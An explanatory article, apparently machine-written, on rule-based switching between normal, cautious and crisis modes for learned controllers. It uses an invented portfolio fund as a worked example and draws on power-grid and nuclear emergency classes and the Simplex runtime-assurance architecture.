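# Rule-based switching between normal, cautious and crisis modes for learned controllers, and the records each switch should leave

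## What operating modes for a learned controller are

A learned controller repeatedly chooses actions using a policy, a mapping from observations to actions that its developers fitted to data or trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward). Researchers have built such controllers to allocate investment portfolios, set the sending rate of network traffic and move robots. These controllers usually do well in conditions that resemble their training, but their behaviour is hard to predict in other conditions. One remedy is to define a few operating modes, often normal, cautious and crisis, each of which limits the controller more tightly than the one before. Fixed rules outside the learned policy determine which mode applies, and the system records every switch.

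The running example is an imaginary fund whose portfolio controller decides each trading day how to split its money between stocks and safer assets. The developers trained the controller on past market data and rewarded it for returns. In that data, stocks and bonds mostly moved in opposite directions. Then a crisis arrives in which they fall together. The controller still produces an allocation that morning, with no sign that it relies on a pattern that has just stopped holding.

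### Why behaviour under stress is hard to predict

Stress means conditions outside, or at the edge of, those on which the developers trained and tested the controller. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts changes in conditions by the part of the problem they alter: the starting situation, the way the world responds to actions, the reward, the observations, or the software that carries out the policy. In its grid-world examples, stationary obstacles begin to move, or the picture of the surroundings shifts by one cell while the surroundings themselves do not change. For the fund, a faulty price feed on a quiet day therefore counts as stress, as a market crash does.

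When the market changes, a single trading policy can keep relying on relationships that were profitable in training but no longer exist. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty of such policies. A controller that performs well on average can still do badly in particular conditions. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) examined Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data and that beats older methods on average. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, the established method BBR kept close to full speed, while Sage slowed down at each loss and delivered 94% less. For each of three learned network controllers, a search for worst cases found realistic conditions that reduced performance by 43 to 64%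 of what was achievable. Because the search deliberately looked for the worst case, these figures show how badly the controllers can perform, not how often they do. Ordinary testing tends to miss such cases because the number of possible sequences of conditions grows exponentially with their length, and a random sample mostly contains sequences in which every method succeeds or every method fails.

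Repeating the training does not settle the matter either. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that policies from identical training can earn similar scores yet behave and fail differently. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies for putting a peg in a hole whose training differed only in the random seed. Some learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which works in simulation but often fails on a real robot. In finance, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, trained five copies of an unconstrained portfolio controller that differed only in the seed. Over a test period of a little more than five years, their total return averaged 116% with a standard deviation of 54 percentage points, so a real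 fund, which would deploy only one of the five, could see a return far from that average.

Training can remove some of this variation. The method of Hussing and colleagues cut the divergence between separately trained policies by up to two orders of magnitude on 18 simulated control tasks. But their measure compares policies in the situations those policies normally visit, so the policies may still disagree under stress. Some policies do cope with unfamiliar conditions. The policy in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026), which earns money by quoting prices to buyers and sellers, stayed profitable beyond the family of market conditions in its training, though with a wider spread of bad outcomes. But nobody can tell beforehand whether a given controller will cope. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems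 with Foundation Models* (2026) that a strong benchmark score for the learned part does not establish that the whole system will stay within its limits or fail safely when conditions shift.

### Modes, caps and triggers

An operating mode is a named state of the whole system that fixes the permitted actions and their limits, called caps. A cap can limit an action, such as the change in the fund's holdings on one day, or the resulting state, such as the share of the fund in stocks. A trigger is a measured condition that causes a switch of mode under the rules, which for the fund might be market volatility above a threshold. A switch to a more restrictive mode is an escalation, and a switch back is a de-escalation. A system's modes, caps and switching rules together form its mode scheme. An escalation record stores the trigger for one switch, the rule applied, the action taken and the result.

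Each day the fund's system takes its readings, the rules set the mode, and the controller proposes an allocation. If the proposal exceeds a cap, the system reduces it before trading, so the executed action can differ from the proposed one. The difference may well be largest in a crisis. In tests by Yıldız and colleagues, a controller that received a label for the current market regime, but no rules, held 55% in stocks in good markets and raised that to 68% in a crisis. A crisis cap on stocks would have prevented the increase, whatever its cause.

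Modes can change which controllers run as well as the caps. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (2021) describes a model racing car with normal, cautious and stopping modes, each with its own group of controllers. The same neural network steers in normal and cautious mode, but when a pedestrian steps onto the track, simpler braking and swerving methods take over. The Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues adopt for their runtime layer, is also based on handing control to a simpler, verified controller.

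### Three senses of "predictable"

Fixed rules make it predictable which mode a system will be in and what limits will then hold, but not what the controller will do within those limits. People who favour mode schemes often say that such schemes make a system predictable, which could refer to any of these three things.

The mode is predictable if the rules are deterministic, meaning that the same recorded inputs, current mode and rule version always give the same next mode. An investor in the fund can then work out which mode a given volatility reading will bring, but cannot be sure of next month's mode because nobody can work out next month's volatility.

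The limits are predictable because they are written in advance and the system applies them to every proposal. The fund can refuse any purchase that would raise its share of stocks above the cap, but prices move after the trade, so a holding that met the cap in the evening can exceed it by morning. The cap also does not limit losses, since the stocks that remain can fall by any amount.

What the controller does inside the caps stays as uncertain as before. If crisis mode permits a stock holding anywhere from nothing up to the cap, the controller may choose nothing, or the cap, or swing between them as fast as the daily limit on changes permits. Tighter caps shrink the room for surprise, and *PPO-HRAP* (2026), a trading method that mixes a learned policy with a fixed rule, makes the exchange explicit in one formula:

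w = (1 − ρ)a + ρr

Here a is the holding that the learned policy proposes, r is the target holding that the rule assigns to current conditions, w is the holding the system executes, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The rule uses past returns and moving averages to determine the market's direction. It measures stress with a scaled reading of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, with one threshold for a stressed market and a higher one for a crisis. When ρ is 0, the policy alone determines the holding. As ρ rises, the range over which the policy can move the executed holding shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, so at 0.75 only a quarter of it remains. At 1, the action is fully predictable and the policy has no influence. Designers can make actions predictable only by giving up what they trained the controller for, so a mode scheme makes only the modes and limits predictable.

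### The alternatives: an off switch and learned caution

The simplest alternative to a set of modes is a single off switch, which stops the learned controller when one reading crosses a threshold. The owner has only one threshold to set and one transition to test, and the controller's behavior after the switch trips is predictable because it takes no actions. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading across a whole market. Where standing still is safe, as for a robot arm in an empty room, a set of modes seems to add little.

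Switching off a fund's controller, by contrast, does not sell its stocks. The fund keeps its existing exposure, and a person has to take over in the middle of a crisis. A single threshold is also hard to set, because a low one shuts off a useful controller on many harmless days, while a high one leaves it unrestrained until the damage is well under way. With a cautious mode, a false alarm does less harm because the controller keeps working under tighter caps. But the extra mode also adds thresholds, transitions and more ways to be in the wrong mode. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* describes two risks for systems that switch between trading policies: slow detection keeps an unsuitable policy in place after the market has changed, and hasty detection causes needless switching.

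The other alternative is to train the policy to be cautious without outside rules. The best argument for this is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, when the road is more slippery and looks unfamiliar. The paper's simplest experiment uses images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned nothing, while an eleventh action, in effect a request for help, always earned 0.25. When tested on pictures of clothing instead, a policy based on a single neural network chose help less than 2% of the time. The paper's method trained many networks on the same digits, drew 20 of them at a time and improved the policy against whichever predicted the worst results. Because the networks' predictions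 were similar for the help action and different for the others, the policy moved towards help without any label marking that action as safe. It chose help for 89% of the clothing pictures when it planned for each picture separately, but only 29% when it planned for all of them at once.

Learned caution can cover hazards that fixed rules miss, because a trigger responds only to hazards that move a measured quantity. If the fund's rules are based on volatility and the danger is a faulty price feed, the system may stay in normal mode throughout. Learned caution has also been applied in finance. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (2026) trains a portfolio policy on generated stress scenarios and shrinks the payoffs as the estimated stress grows, which discourages large exposures. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* gives its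 policy extra training on the market conditions with the poorest results, which raised average profit and made it less variable in two stress tests.

The weakness of learned caution is that it comes from the same training as the rest of the policy's behavior. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that, in a version of the digit task with noisy rewards, networks that had seen only 1% of the training images showed no caution. They present their method as an addition to human safety planning, not a replacement for it. Retraining for hard conditions can also damage ordinary performance, because all situations share the same network weights. When Hè and colleagues retrained Sage on difficult cases, it recovered only part of the speed it had lost on those cases and became slower on normal benchmarks. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) states more generally that an agent in a fully general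 environment cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs some outside guidance.

Yıldız and colleagues offer the most direct comparison for portfolios. They wrote six rules whose thresholds changed with the market regime, and added to the training objective an estimate of the chance that the policy's own allocation would satisfy them. With nothing correcting it during the test, the policy broke the rules on 4.8% of days, against 96 to 98% for policies without such training. On crisis days the figure was 25%, and it varied widely between the five copies of the policy. A simple fixed procedure, which looked up the current regime and moved an equal-weight portfolio into the permitted range, never broke the rules because it was designed to follow them, though this assumes the regime label was correct. It also earned more than the rule-trained policies, 58% against about 40%, but this is weak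 evidence because it comes from a single test period with no trading costs. Yıldız and colleagues still call an outside layer of enforcement "non-negotiable" in production, and see learned compliance as a way to give that layer less to correct. This division seems right, since a careful policy can reduce the number of bad proposals, and fixed caps give the owner something to promise investors beforehand.

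### The origin in power grids

Operating modes are older than learned controllers. Dy Liacco (1967), in *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, set out three operating states for the electricity network of the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company. In the preventive state, his name for normal operation, the network meets all demand at minimum cost while the control system acts early against possible trouble. In the emergency state, for instance when voltage or frequency falls towards unsafe levels, the control system tries to relieve the strain on the network and serve as many customers as possible, and cost becomes secondary. In the restorative state, after some customers have lost supply, it tries to reconnect them safely and as quickly as possible. The design was meant to prevent major shutdowns, and a general off switch for the grid would cause one.

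The company had approved the project in 1964, a year before a major blackout in the north-eastern United States made the security of running networks a pressing concern. In *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (1992), Balu, Bertram and colleagues called Dy Liacco's paper the most significant early work on the subject and credited it with defining the concept of operating states. In *Operating under stress and strain* (1978), Fink and Carlsen defined control objectives for various levels and types of emergency. The 1992 review also describes an alert state, in which the network works normally but could not withstand every likely disturbance.

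The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) now defines states of this kind in law, using measured conditions to distinguish normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration states. A network enters the alert state, for example, if it loses more than 20% of its reserve capacity for over 30 minutes and has no means of replacing it. It enters the emergency state if it violates an operating limit or if the operator's essential tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, so being unable to monitor the grid for that long is itself an emergency. According to Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, events cause the important transitions to worse states, and operators bring about the recovery.

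Unlike a grid's state, a learned controller's mode is a setting. A grid is in an emergency as soon as it violates its limits, whether or not anyone has noticed, but the fund is in crisis mode only if its rules have put it there. Those rules can switch modes too late, or for a crisis that never comes.

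## How the switching rules work, with a worked example

The switching rules form a state machine, meaning a finite list of modes and a function that determines the next one:

next mode = f(current mode, readings, timers, rule version)

For the fund, the readings are the day's measurements, such as a stress reading based on market volatility. The timers hold what the rules need from earlier days, such as the number of calm readings in a row. The rule version identifies the thresholds in force, because the same reading can lead to a different mode after someone edits the thresholds. Nothing else may affect the result. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026) describes a pipeline that carries out software tasks automatically. The pipeline's state machine meets the same condition, since its transitions depend only on observable state and inputs.

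A second formula turns the controller's proposal into a trade:

executed action = the permitted action closest to the proposed action

If stocks are capped at 60%, a proposal of 68% becomes 60%, and a proposal of 40% goes through unchanged. The first formula does not include the proposal, so the controller cannot directly loosen its own limits.

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, apply a similar separation to a network security system with three states, Monitor, Alert and Enforce. An AI component can recommend a change of state, but only a separate program of fixed rules can commit it. That program first checks who requested the change, what evidence supports it and whether the rules permit it. After committing the change, it checks that the products enforcing the policy have reached the new state. If they have not, it returns the system to the last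 validated state, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The fund needs the same check, since crisis mode achieves nothing if the order system still applies the old cap. But returning to the previous mode after a failed escalation would restore the looser cap, so the fund should stay in the tighter mode and try again.

Agbedo and Qu ran 36 scripted scenarios through this procedure and through a scripted imitation of human operators. On a score from 0 to 1 that combined the quality of the records with the ability to reverse a change, the rule-based procedure averaged 0.97 and the imitation 0.72. The scoring rules differed between the two, so the gap does not measure the benefit of the state machine alone. One scenario also exposed a fault in the program, which refused a change without logging the refusal, even though a refusal is also a result of the rules.

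With so few modes, a developer can test every possible move. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026), a control layer for AI agents that do office work, has four states and therefore 16 ordered pairs of states. Its developers tried all 16, and the program accepted the five moves on its list and rejected the other 11. The fund has three modes and therefore nine pairs. Such a test confirms that the code permits only the listed moves, but it does not show whether the thresholds are good.

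### Fifteen days in an invented fund

The numbers in this example are invented. The fund may hold up to 100% in stocks in normal mode, 60% in cautious mode and 25% in crisis mode. It enters cautious mode when the stress reading is 0.8 or higher and crisis mode when it is 1.8 or higher. It leaves crisis mode for cautious mode after three readings in a row below 1.3, and leaves cautious mode for normal mode after three in a row below 0.5. The count of readings below the exit threshold restarts at zero after every switch.

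Hysteresis and dwell time both slow the return to a looser mode. Hysteresis is the gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, which is 0.3 for cautious mode and 0.5 for crisis mode. Dwell time is the minimum time before de-escalation, here three calm readings in a row. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the fund used neither and only compared each reading with 0.8 and 1.8.

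| Day | Stress reading | Calm readings in a row | Mode under the fund's rules | Mode with single thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | – | normal | normal |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | cautious | cautious |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | cautious | normal |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | cautious | cautious |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0 | crisis | crisis |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0 | crisis | crisis |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0 | crisis | cautious |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1 | crisis | cautious |
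| 9 | 1.1 | 2 | crisis | cautious |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3 | cautious | cautious |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0 | cautious | cautious |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0 | cautious | normal |
| 13 | 0.4 | 1 | cautious | normal |
| 14 | 0.4 | 2 | cautious | normal |
| 15 | 0.4 | 3 | normal | normal |

The fund switches four times, on days 2, 5, 10 and 15. With single thresholds it would switch six times. The two extra switches would come on days 3 and 4, when the reading dips to 0.7 and the fund would return to normal mode for one day before stress rises again. Engineers call such rapid switching near a threshold "chatter". For a fund, it means buying stocks one day and selling them the next. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds in simulation that frequent switching can make physical systems unstable even when each mode is stable on its own.

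On these readings, either device alone would have been enough. Hysteresis without dwell time gives switches on days 2, 5, 8 and 13, and dwell time with single thresholds gives them on days 2, 5, 9 and 14. But the devices protect against different patterns of readings. If one reading of 0.4 fell between two stressed days, hysteresis alone would let the fund leave its current mode, while dwell time would keep it there. If the reading alternated between four days at 0.7 and four at 0.9 for a month, dwell time alone would let the fund switch back and forth, while hysteresis would keep it in cautious mode throughout.

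Both devices keep the fund in restrictive modes longer. Under its own rules, the fund spends five days in crisis mode and eight in cautious mode, compared with two and seven under single thresholds. If stocks rebounded on day 8, the fund would gain little.

Hysteresis also explains why the current mode must be an input to f. A reading of 0.7 leaves the fund in normal mode if it was already there, but on day 3 it leaves the fund in cautious mode. The current mode is easy to leave out. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a state machine for the software tools that AI agents use to run mobile phone networks. Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100. A tool moves from Trusted to Monitored when its score falls below 70, and it returns only with a score of at least 80 and, by default, 14 days without an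 anomaly. Yet the paper also gives a formula that determines the state from the score alone. At a score of 75, that formula always gives Monitored, but under the switching rules a Trusted tool with that score stays Trusted.

Restarting the count after each switch also matters, although it makes no difference in these 15 days. Suppose the reading fell from 2.1 to 0.3 overnight and stayed there. With a restart, the fund would reach cautious mode on the third calm day and normal mode on the sixth. Without one, it could reach normal mode on the fourth, because the same readings would count towards leaving both crisis and cautious modes.

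### When two limits conflict

The fund also limits changes in its stock holding to 10 percentage points a day. On day 5 it holds 58% in stocks, the controller proposes 68%, and the switch to crisis mode lowers the cap to 25%. The daily limit allows only holdings from 48% to 68%, all of which are above the cap. No action is permitted under both rules, so the second formula has no solution.

In this example the daily limit takes priority, and the fund moves towards the cap as fast as that limit permits. If x is the current holding, a the proposal, C the cap and d the daily limit, the rule is:

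executed holding = the value between x − d and x + d that is closest to min(a, C)

On day 5, min(68, 25) is 25, and the closest value to 25 between 48 and 68 is 48. If the controller keeps proposing at least 25% and price changes do not alter the percentages, the holding falls to 48% on day 5, 38% on day 6, 28% on day 7 and 25% on day 8. It ends days 5, 6 and 7 above the crisis cap, by 23, 13 and 3 percentage points. If stocks lost 5% on each of days 6, 7 and 8, the excess would cost the fund about 2% of its value.

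The alternative is to give the cap priority and sell 33 percentage points of stock on day 5. That keeps stock within the 25% maximum, but the fund may get poor prices for a large sale in a falling market. The fund could also limit purchases to 10 points a day and permit faster sales, or set a larger daily limit in crisis mode. Any of these can be reasonable, but the fund needs to choose one beforehand. Otherwise the result depends on the order in which the programmer happens to write two lines of code. Applying the cap first and then the daily limit produces 48% stock, while the opposite order produces 25%.

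Stating the priority vaguely is also dangerous. "The daily limit overrides the cap" could mean that the system ignores the cap whenever the two conflict. The permitted holding closest to the proposal would then be 68%, so the fund would buy stocks on the day it entered crisis mode.

### Rule priority and missing data

Switching rules can also conflict. In *LEMCA* (2026), which uses a language model to design mode-switching controllers, the system evaluates all the rules for leaving the current mode at every step and follows the first one in the list that applies. *HEXIS* (2026), which turns written instructions for AI agents into state machines, also checks its rules from top to bottom. Its lists can end with an unconditional "else" rule, and the machine has a designated fallback state.

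First-match ordering is risky because moving a line can change which mode the fund enters. Suppose the fund's file lists "enter cautious mode at 0.8" above "enter crisis mode at 1.8". If the fund is in normal mode and the reading is 2.1, both rules apply, but the fund enters only cautious mode because that rule comes first. If the lines were swapped, it would enter crisis mode. It is safer to check every rule and choose the most restrictive mode that applies, because the result then does not depend on the order.

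US nuclear plants follow that convention. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires each operating plant to have observable triggers, fixed in advance, for each emergency class: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, plants should identify every trigger that has been met and declare the highest class among them. Triggers of the same class do not add up, so two Alerts remain an Alert (NEI 2012). The fund could adopt the same rule for a volatility trigger and a second trigger based on losses. But two moderate warnings from unrelated sources may be worse than one, in which case a designer would have to write a separate rule for the combination.

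Missing data needs its own rule. If the price feed stops, the fund has no reading to compare with its thresholds, and a program that carries on as usual will stay in its current mode until the feed returns. The usual remedy is to treat missing data as a reason to escalate. NEI applies this principle to time limits. If a plant detects an ongoing release of radioactive material and does not know when it began, staff should assume that the release has already exceeded the time limit, unless data show otherwise. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), which sets out a design for company computer systems in which AI agents act under fixed policies, applies the principle to permissions. The checkpoint that approves an agent's actions must refuse them if its list of withdrawn permissions is older than a fixed limit, or if it cannot write the action to the log.

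The software must also detect missing data. If a broken volatility feed sent zeros, they would count as calm readings, and the fund would leave crisis mode after three days. NEI warns plants against triggers such as "off-scale low" because staff may be unable to tell such a reading from an instrument failure. The fund could reject zeros and values unchanged since the day before, avoid counting missing readings as calm, and switch to at least cautious mode until the feed returns. Going straight to crisis mode for every outage would be excessive, since feeds fail far more often than markets crash.

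### Manual reset

A scheme can require a person to approve a return to a looser mode. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, a Monitored tool can regain Trusted status automatically. A Restricted tool, which may read data but not change anything, normally needs an operator's approval to move up. Operators can permit automatic recovery for these tools when they change the policy. A Revoked tool, which may do nothing, needs approval and evidence that someone has addressed the cause. Repeated revocations double the observation period for a returning tool, up to eight times the original length.

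The case for approval is strongest when the trigger measures the controller itself. A Revoked tool cannot cause new anomalies, and the penalties for old ones fade, so its score can improve while the fault remains. The fund would have the same problem if its trigger counted erratic trades, because tight caps prevent many of those trades and the reading would soon be calm. But market volatility mostly rises and falls independently of one fund's holdings, so three calm readings are reasonable evidence that the danger has eased.

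The drawback is that the fund stays in crisis mode until someone acts, perhaps over a holiday. NEI's guidance leaves more room for judgement in both directions. The person in charge of a plant's emergency response can declare an emergency if they judge that conditions fit the definition of a class, even when no numerical trigger has fired, and can declare one early if a trigger seems imminent. That covers hazards nobody listed, but two competent people could reach different decisions from the same data. The fund can keep f deterministic by treating a manual order as one more reading, recorded with a name and a time. A reviewer can then reproduce everything except the person's decision.

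### Whether a system may skip a level

The worked example doesn't include a direct move from normal to crisis mode, because the fund is already in cautious mode when the reading reaches 2.1. Sharma and colleagues forbid the equivalent move. If a Trusted tool's score drops from 80 to 20, crossing several thresholds at once, the tool moves only to Monitored. By default, it must stay there for 24 hours before it can become Restricted, then stay Restricted for four hours before it can become Revoked, so moving from Trusted to Revoked takes at least 28 hours.

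They give two reasons. First, one severe penalty should not move a tool through every level, because it may reflect a temporary problem such as planned maintenance. Second, operators get a guaranteed period to examine the tool before the system cuts it off. Both concerns are sensible when revocation ends every session and other services depend on the tool.

A Monitored tool keeps all its powers and is only observed more closely, so a badly broken tool could go on altering network settings for a day. In the paper's example, another company's agent stops using the tool's recommendations as soon as it receives the notice, but the Monitored state does not require this. The scheme also makes exceptions for new tools and policy changes. A new tool still in its learning period goes straight to Revoked after a critical violation, and when an operator changes the policy, the system can take a tool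 through several levels in one pass without the waiting times. If a critical violation justifies a jump to Revoked in a tool's first week, it is hard to see why the same violation should not justify one later.

Under the nuclear rule, staff declare the highest class that applies, whatever the previous one was, so they can skip intermediate classes. This seems the better model for the fund, because the fund can reverse a switch to crisis mode within days and an unnecessary switch does limited damage. If the strictest mode is hard to undo, requiring an intermediate step makes more sense, provided the controller can safely wait in the intermediate mode.

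The effect of letting the controller skip cautious mode depends on whether the mode caps or the daily limit takes priority. Suppose the fund is in normal mode with 90% in stocks when a reading of 2.1 arrives. If the caps override the daily limit, jumping straight to crisis mode cuts the holding to 25% that day, while a compulsory stop in cautious mode cuts it to 60%. If the daily limit overrides the caps, the holding falls to 80% that day and 70% the next, whether or not the controller skips cautious mode.

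### Restricting at once, relaxing later

The fund escalates on a single reading but needs three to de-escalate. Goujon's AAM/5C model proposes a similar asymmetry for changes to the policies themselves. Either of two designated officials can lower a limit or withdraw a permission immediately and tell others afterwards. Raising a limit requires both signatures, and such changes must not take effect faster than a minimum dwell time allows. Goujon's reason is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. AAM/5C is a conceptual design and Goujon reports no measurements, so the case for it depends on that argument.

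The argument works where a restriction means doing less. Refusing a request to change a server setting, for example, leaves the server as it was. But a lower cap can force the fund to sell stocks, and selling in response to a false alarm costs money. Suppose the fund starts with 90% in stocks, and a faulty feed reports 2.1 on one quiet day while every other reading is 0.3. Under the rules above, with the daily limit taking priority, the fund spends three days in crisis mode and three in cautious mode. Its stock holding falls to 60% and, if the controller keeps proposing 90%, does not return to 90% until the ninth day.

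Sharma and colleagues address this problem in the opposite way, by delaying most restrictions so that brief anomalies can fade first. Moves from Trusted to Monitored are immediate, but they take away no powers. A similar delay would hurt the fund in the worked example. If the fund required three readings of 1.8 or higher before entering crisis mode, it would never enter it, because only days 5 and 6 qualify.

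Quickly checking the reading itself protects better against false alarms. NEI asks staff to base declarations on valid indications, for instance by checking one instrument against a redundant one, but under the regulations they are still expected to declare within 15 minutes of the information becoming available. The fund could compare its volatility reading with a second supplier's and escalate anyway if the comparison were not finished by a set time. Restrictions would then apply almost at once, and a single faulty feed would rarely trigger them.

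The asymmetry can also go too far. If every escalation is easy and every return is slow, frequent short shocks will keep the fund in restrictive modes most of the time, and its investors will pay for a controller whose training is seldom used. Goujon warns that hysteresis must be calibrated in both directions, because reacting too slowly can make oscillations worse.

### What determinism requires of the software

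Rules that are deterministic as written can still produce different modes on different computers. *Gubernaut* (2026), a program that regulates the behaviour of language-model agents, avoids this by using no random sampling and no learned parameters, so the same sequence of inputs gives the same sequence of states on any machine. It also logs the input, state and output at every step.

The fund would need to store a version number for its thresholds with every result. Otherwise, a reviewer who runs an old reading through today's rules may get a different mode and suspect a fault. Goujon's design gives each set of policies a version number that can only increase. To bring back an earlier policy, operators republish it under a new number, so each number refers to one policy in one period.

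Rounding needs a fixed rule because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard binary arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.7 gives a number slightly below 0.8. A fund that added those two parts to get its stress reading would stay in normal mode, even though the exact sum calls for cautious mode. With three or more parts, the order of addition can also change the last digit. The fund can avoid both problems by rounding every reading to two decimal places before comparing it with a threshold, or by storing readings as whole hundredths.

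The system must also process events in a fixed order. Suppose a reading of 2.1 and a manual command to enter cautious mode arrive in the same second. The fund ends up in crisis mode if the system handles the command first, and in cautious mode if it handles the reading first. Numbering events as they arrive and processing them by number makes the result repeatable, but the designers must still choose whether a manual command can override a new crisis reading.

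Finally, all parts of the system must use one clock. A trading day ends at different times in Tokyo and New York, and if two machines have different dates, one can count a third calm reading before the other does. The rules should also specify which of the day's readings counts. If stress reaches 1.9 at noon and closes at 1.6, the fund enters crisis mode if the rules use the day's highest value, but not if they use the closing value. NEI requires plants to declare an emergency even if the event that met the trigger has already ended, which corresponds to using the highest value. When a reviewer reruns the day, the program must take the times from the stored data, because using the current time would change the length of every timer.

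### A learned detector as the trigger

Software can meet all these conditions and still switch at moments nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the fund replaced its volatility reading with an anomaly detector, a neural network that scores how unusual the day's market data look. If the fund freezes the network's weights and fixes its arithmetic, the same data always produce the same score, and f remains deterministic. But without running the network, an investor cannot tell which market conditions will produce a score of 1.8, and even its developers may have to try examples to find out. Like learned caution, the detector can be unreliable under stress, when the fund needs it.

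Any threshold causes some abrupt change. At a reading of 1.79 the cap stays at 60%, and at 1.80 it drops to 25%. *Bounded Local Generator Classes for Deterministic State Evolution* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule for ties removes the ambiguity at such a boundary but not the jump across it. People can at least watch a published volatility index approach the threshold, whereas a network's score may move from 0.7 to 1.9 because of a change in the data that looks trivial to a person.

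Sharma and colleagues chose a simple weighted sum for their trust score partly for this reason. In their example, a faulty update makes a tool's recommendations drift from the approved settings. The drift has a penalty of 60 and a weight of 0.3, which takes 18 points off the starting score of 100. A drop in network performance takes off another 10 and an anomaly takes off 3, which leaves 69, just below the threshold for Monitored. Any operator can repeat that calculation, see which problem lowered the score most and work out how much further decline would lead to the next state. Sharma and colleagues accept that a neural network might capture connections between the penalties that the sum misses, but companies that share a network need to agree on how each score was calculated.

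Learned detectors can still be useful, since they may detect a strange pattern that leaves volatility unchanged. *LEMCA* uses a learned monitor in each mode to determine from the available sensors when to switch. Agbedo and Qu keep a rule-based program between the detector and the switch, which adds useful checks on authority and evidence. However, if the program approves every recommendation above a confidence threshold, the detector in effect determines the mode. Their experiment cannot show how well this arrangement works with a real detector, because they took the confidence values from labels in the data.

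The fund could let a high detector score move it from normal to cautious mode, but let only the volatility reading trigger crisis mode or allow a return to a less restrictive mode. An unexpected score might then reduce the fund's exposure for a few days, but it could never raise a cap. The fund would also have to include the network's weights in the rule version, since retraining the detector changes the switching rules even if every written threshold stays the same.

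## What proofs can and cannot guarantee

Fixed rules make every switch repeatable, but the switch can still come too late. Tests can only show that it came in time in the cases tested. A proof can cover every case a mathematical model allows, provided its assumptions hold. The assumptions usually concern how fast conditions can worsen, what the fallback controller can do and whether the readings are correct, all of which are least certain under stress.

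### The Simplex architecture

The best-known proofs concern the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade the software of a running plant. In one of its examples, a factory never adopts a better production process because the last change to the control code halted the line and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, the factory could try new code while a trusted controller was ready to take over. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) made this a general principle. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

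A Simplex system has a learned or otherwise complex controller, a verified fallback controller and a decision module. In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes an action, and the decision module predicts which states could follow and checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from there. If it could, the system executes the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This check does not require the module to assess whether the proposal is a good one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) proposes rejecting any command that might lead to instability and accepting the rest.

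Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program can reorder a list but cannot add, delete or alter items, and a checker confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program's result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one derived from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

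### Deriving the switching condition

The decision module should switch before the system reaches a limit, while the fallback can still keep it safe. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, one metre before a pedestrian crossing, can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely.

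The module also has to allow for the time between checks, because the learned controller may do its worst until the next one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the test as imagining one more interval under the complex controller and the fallback from then on. If any state that could result is unsafe, before or after the handover, the module must switch now. The condition for leaving the learned controller in charge is therefore:

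every state it could reach before the next check is safe, and every state it could be in at that check is recoverable

Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, use a car approaching a crossing as an example. Let v be its speed, a its greatest acceleration, b its greatest braking and Δ the time between checks. In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole interval and then brakes as hard as it can, so the module must switch if the distance to the crossing is less than:

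vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / 2b

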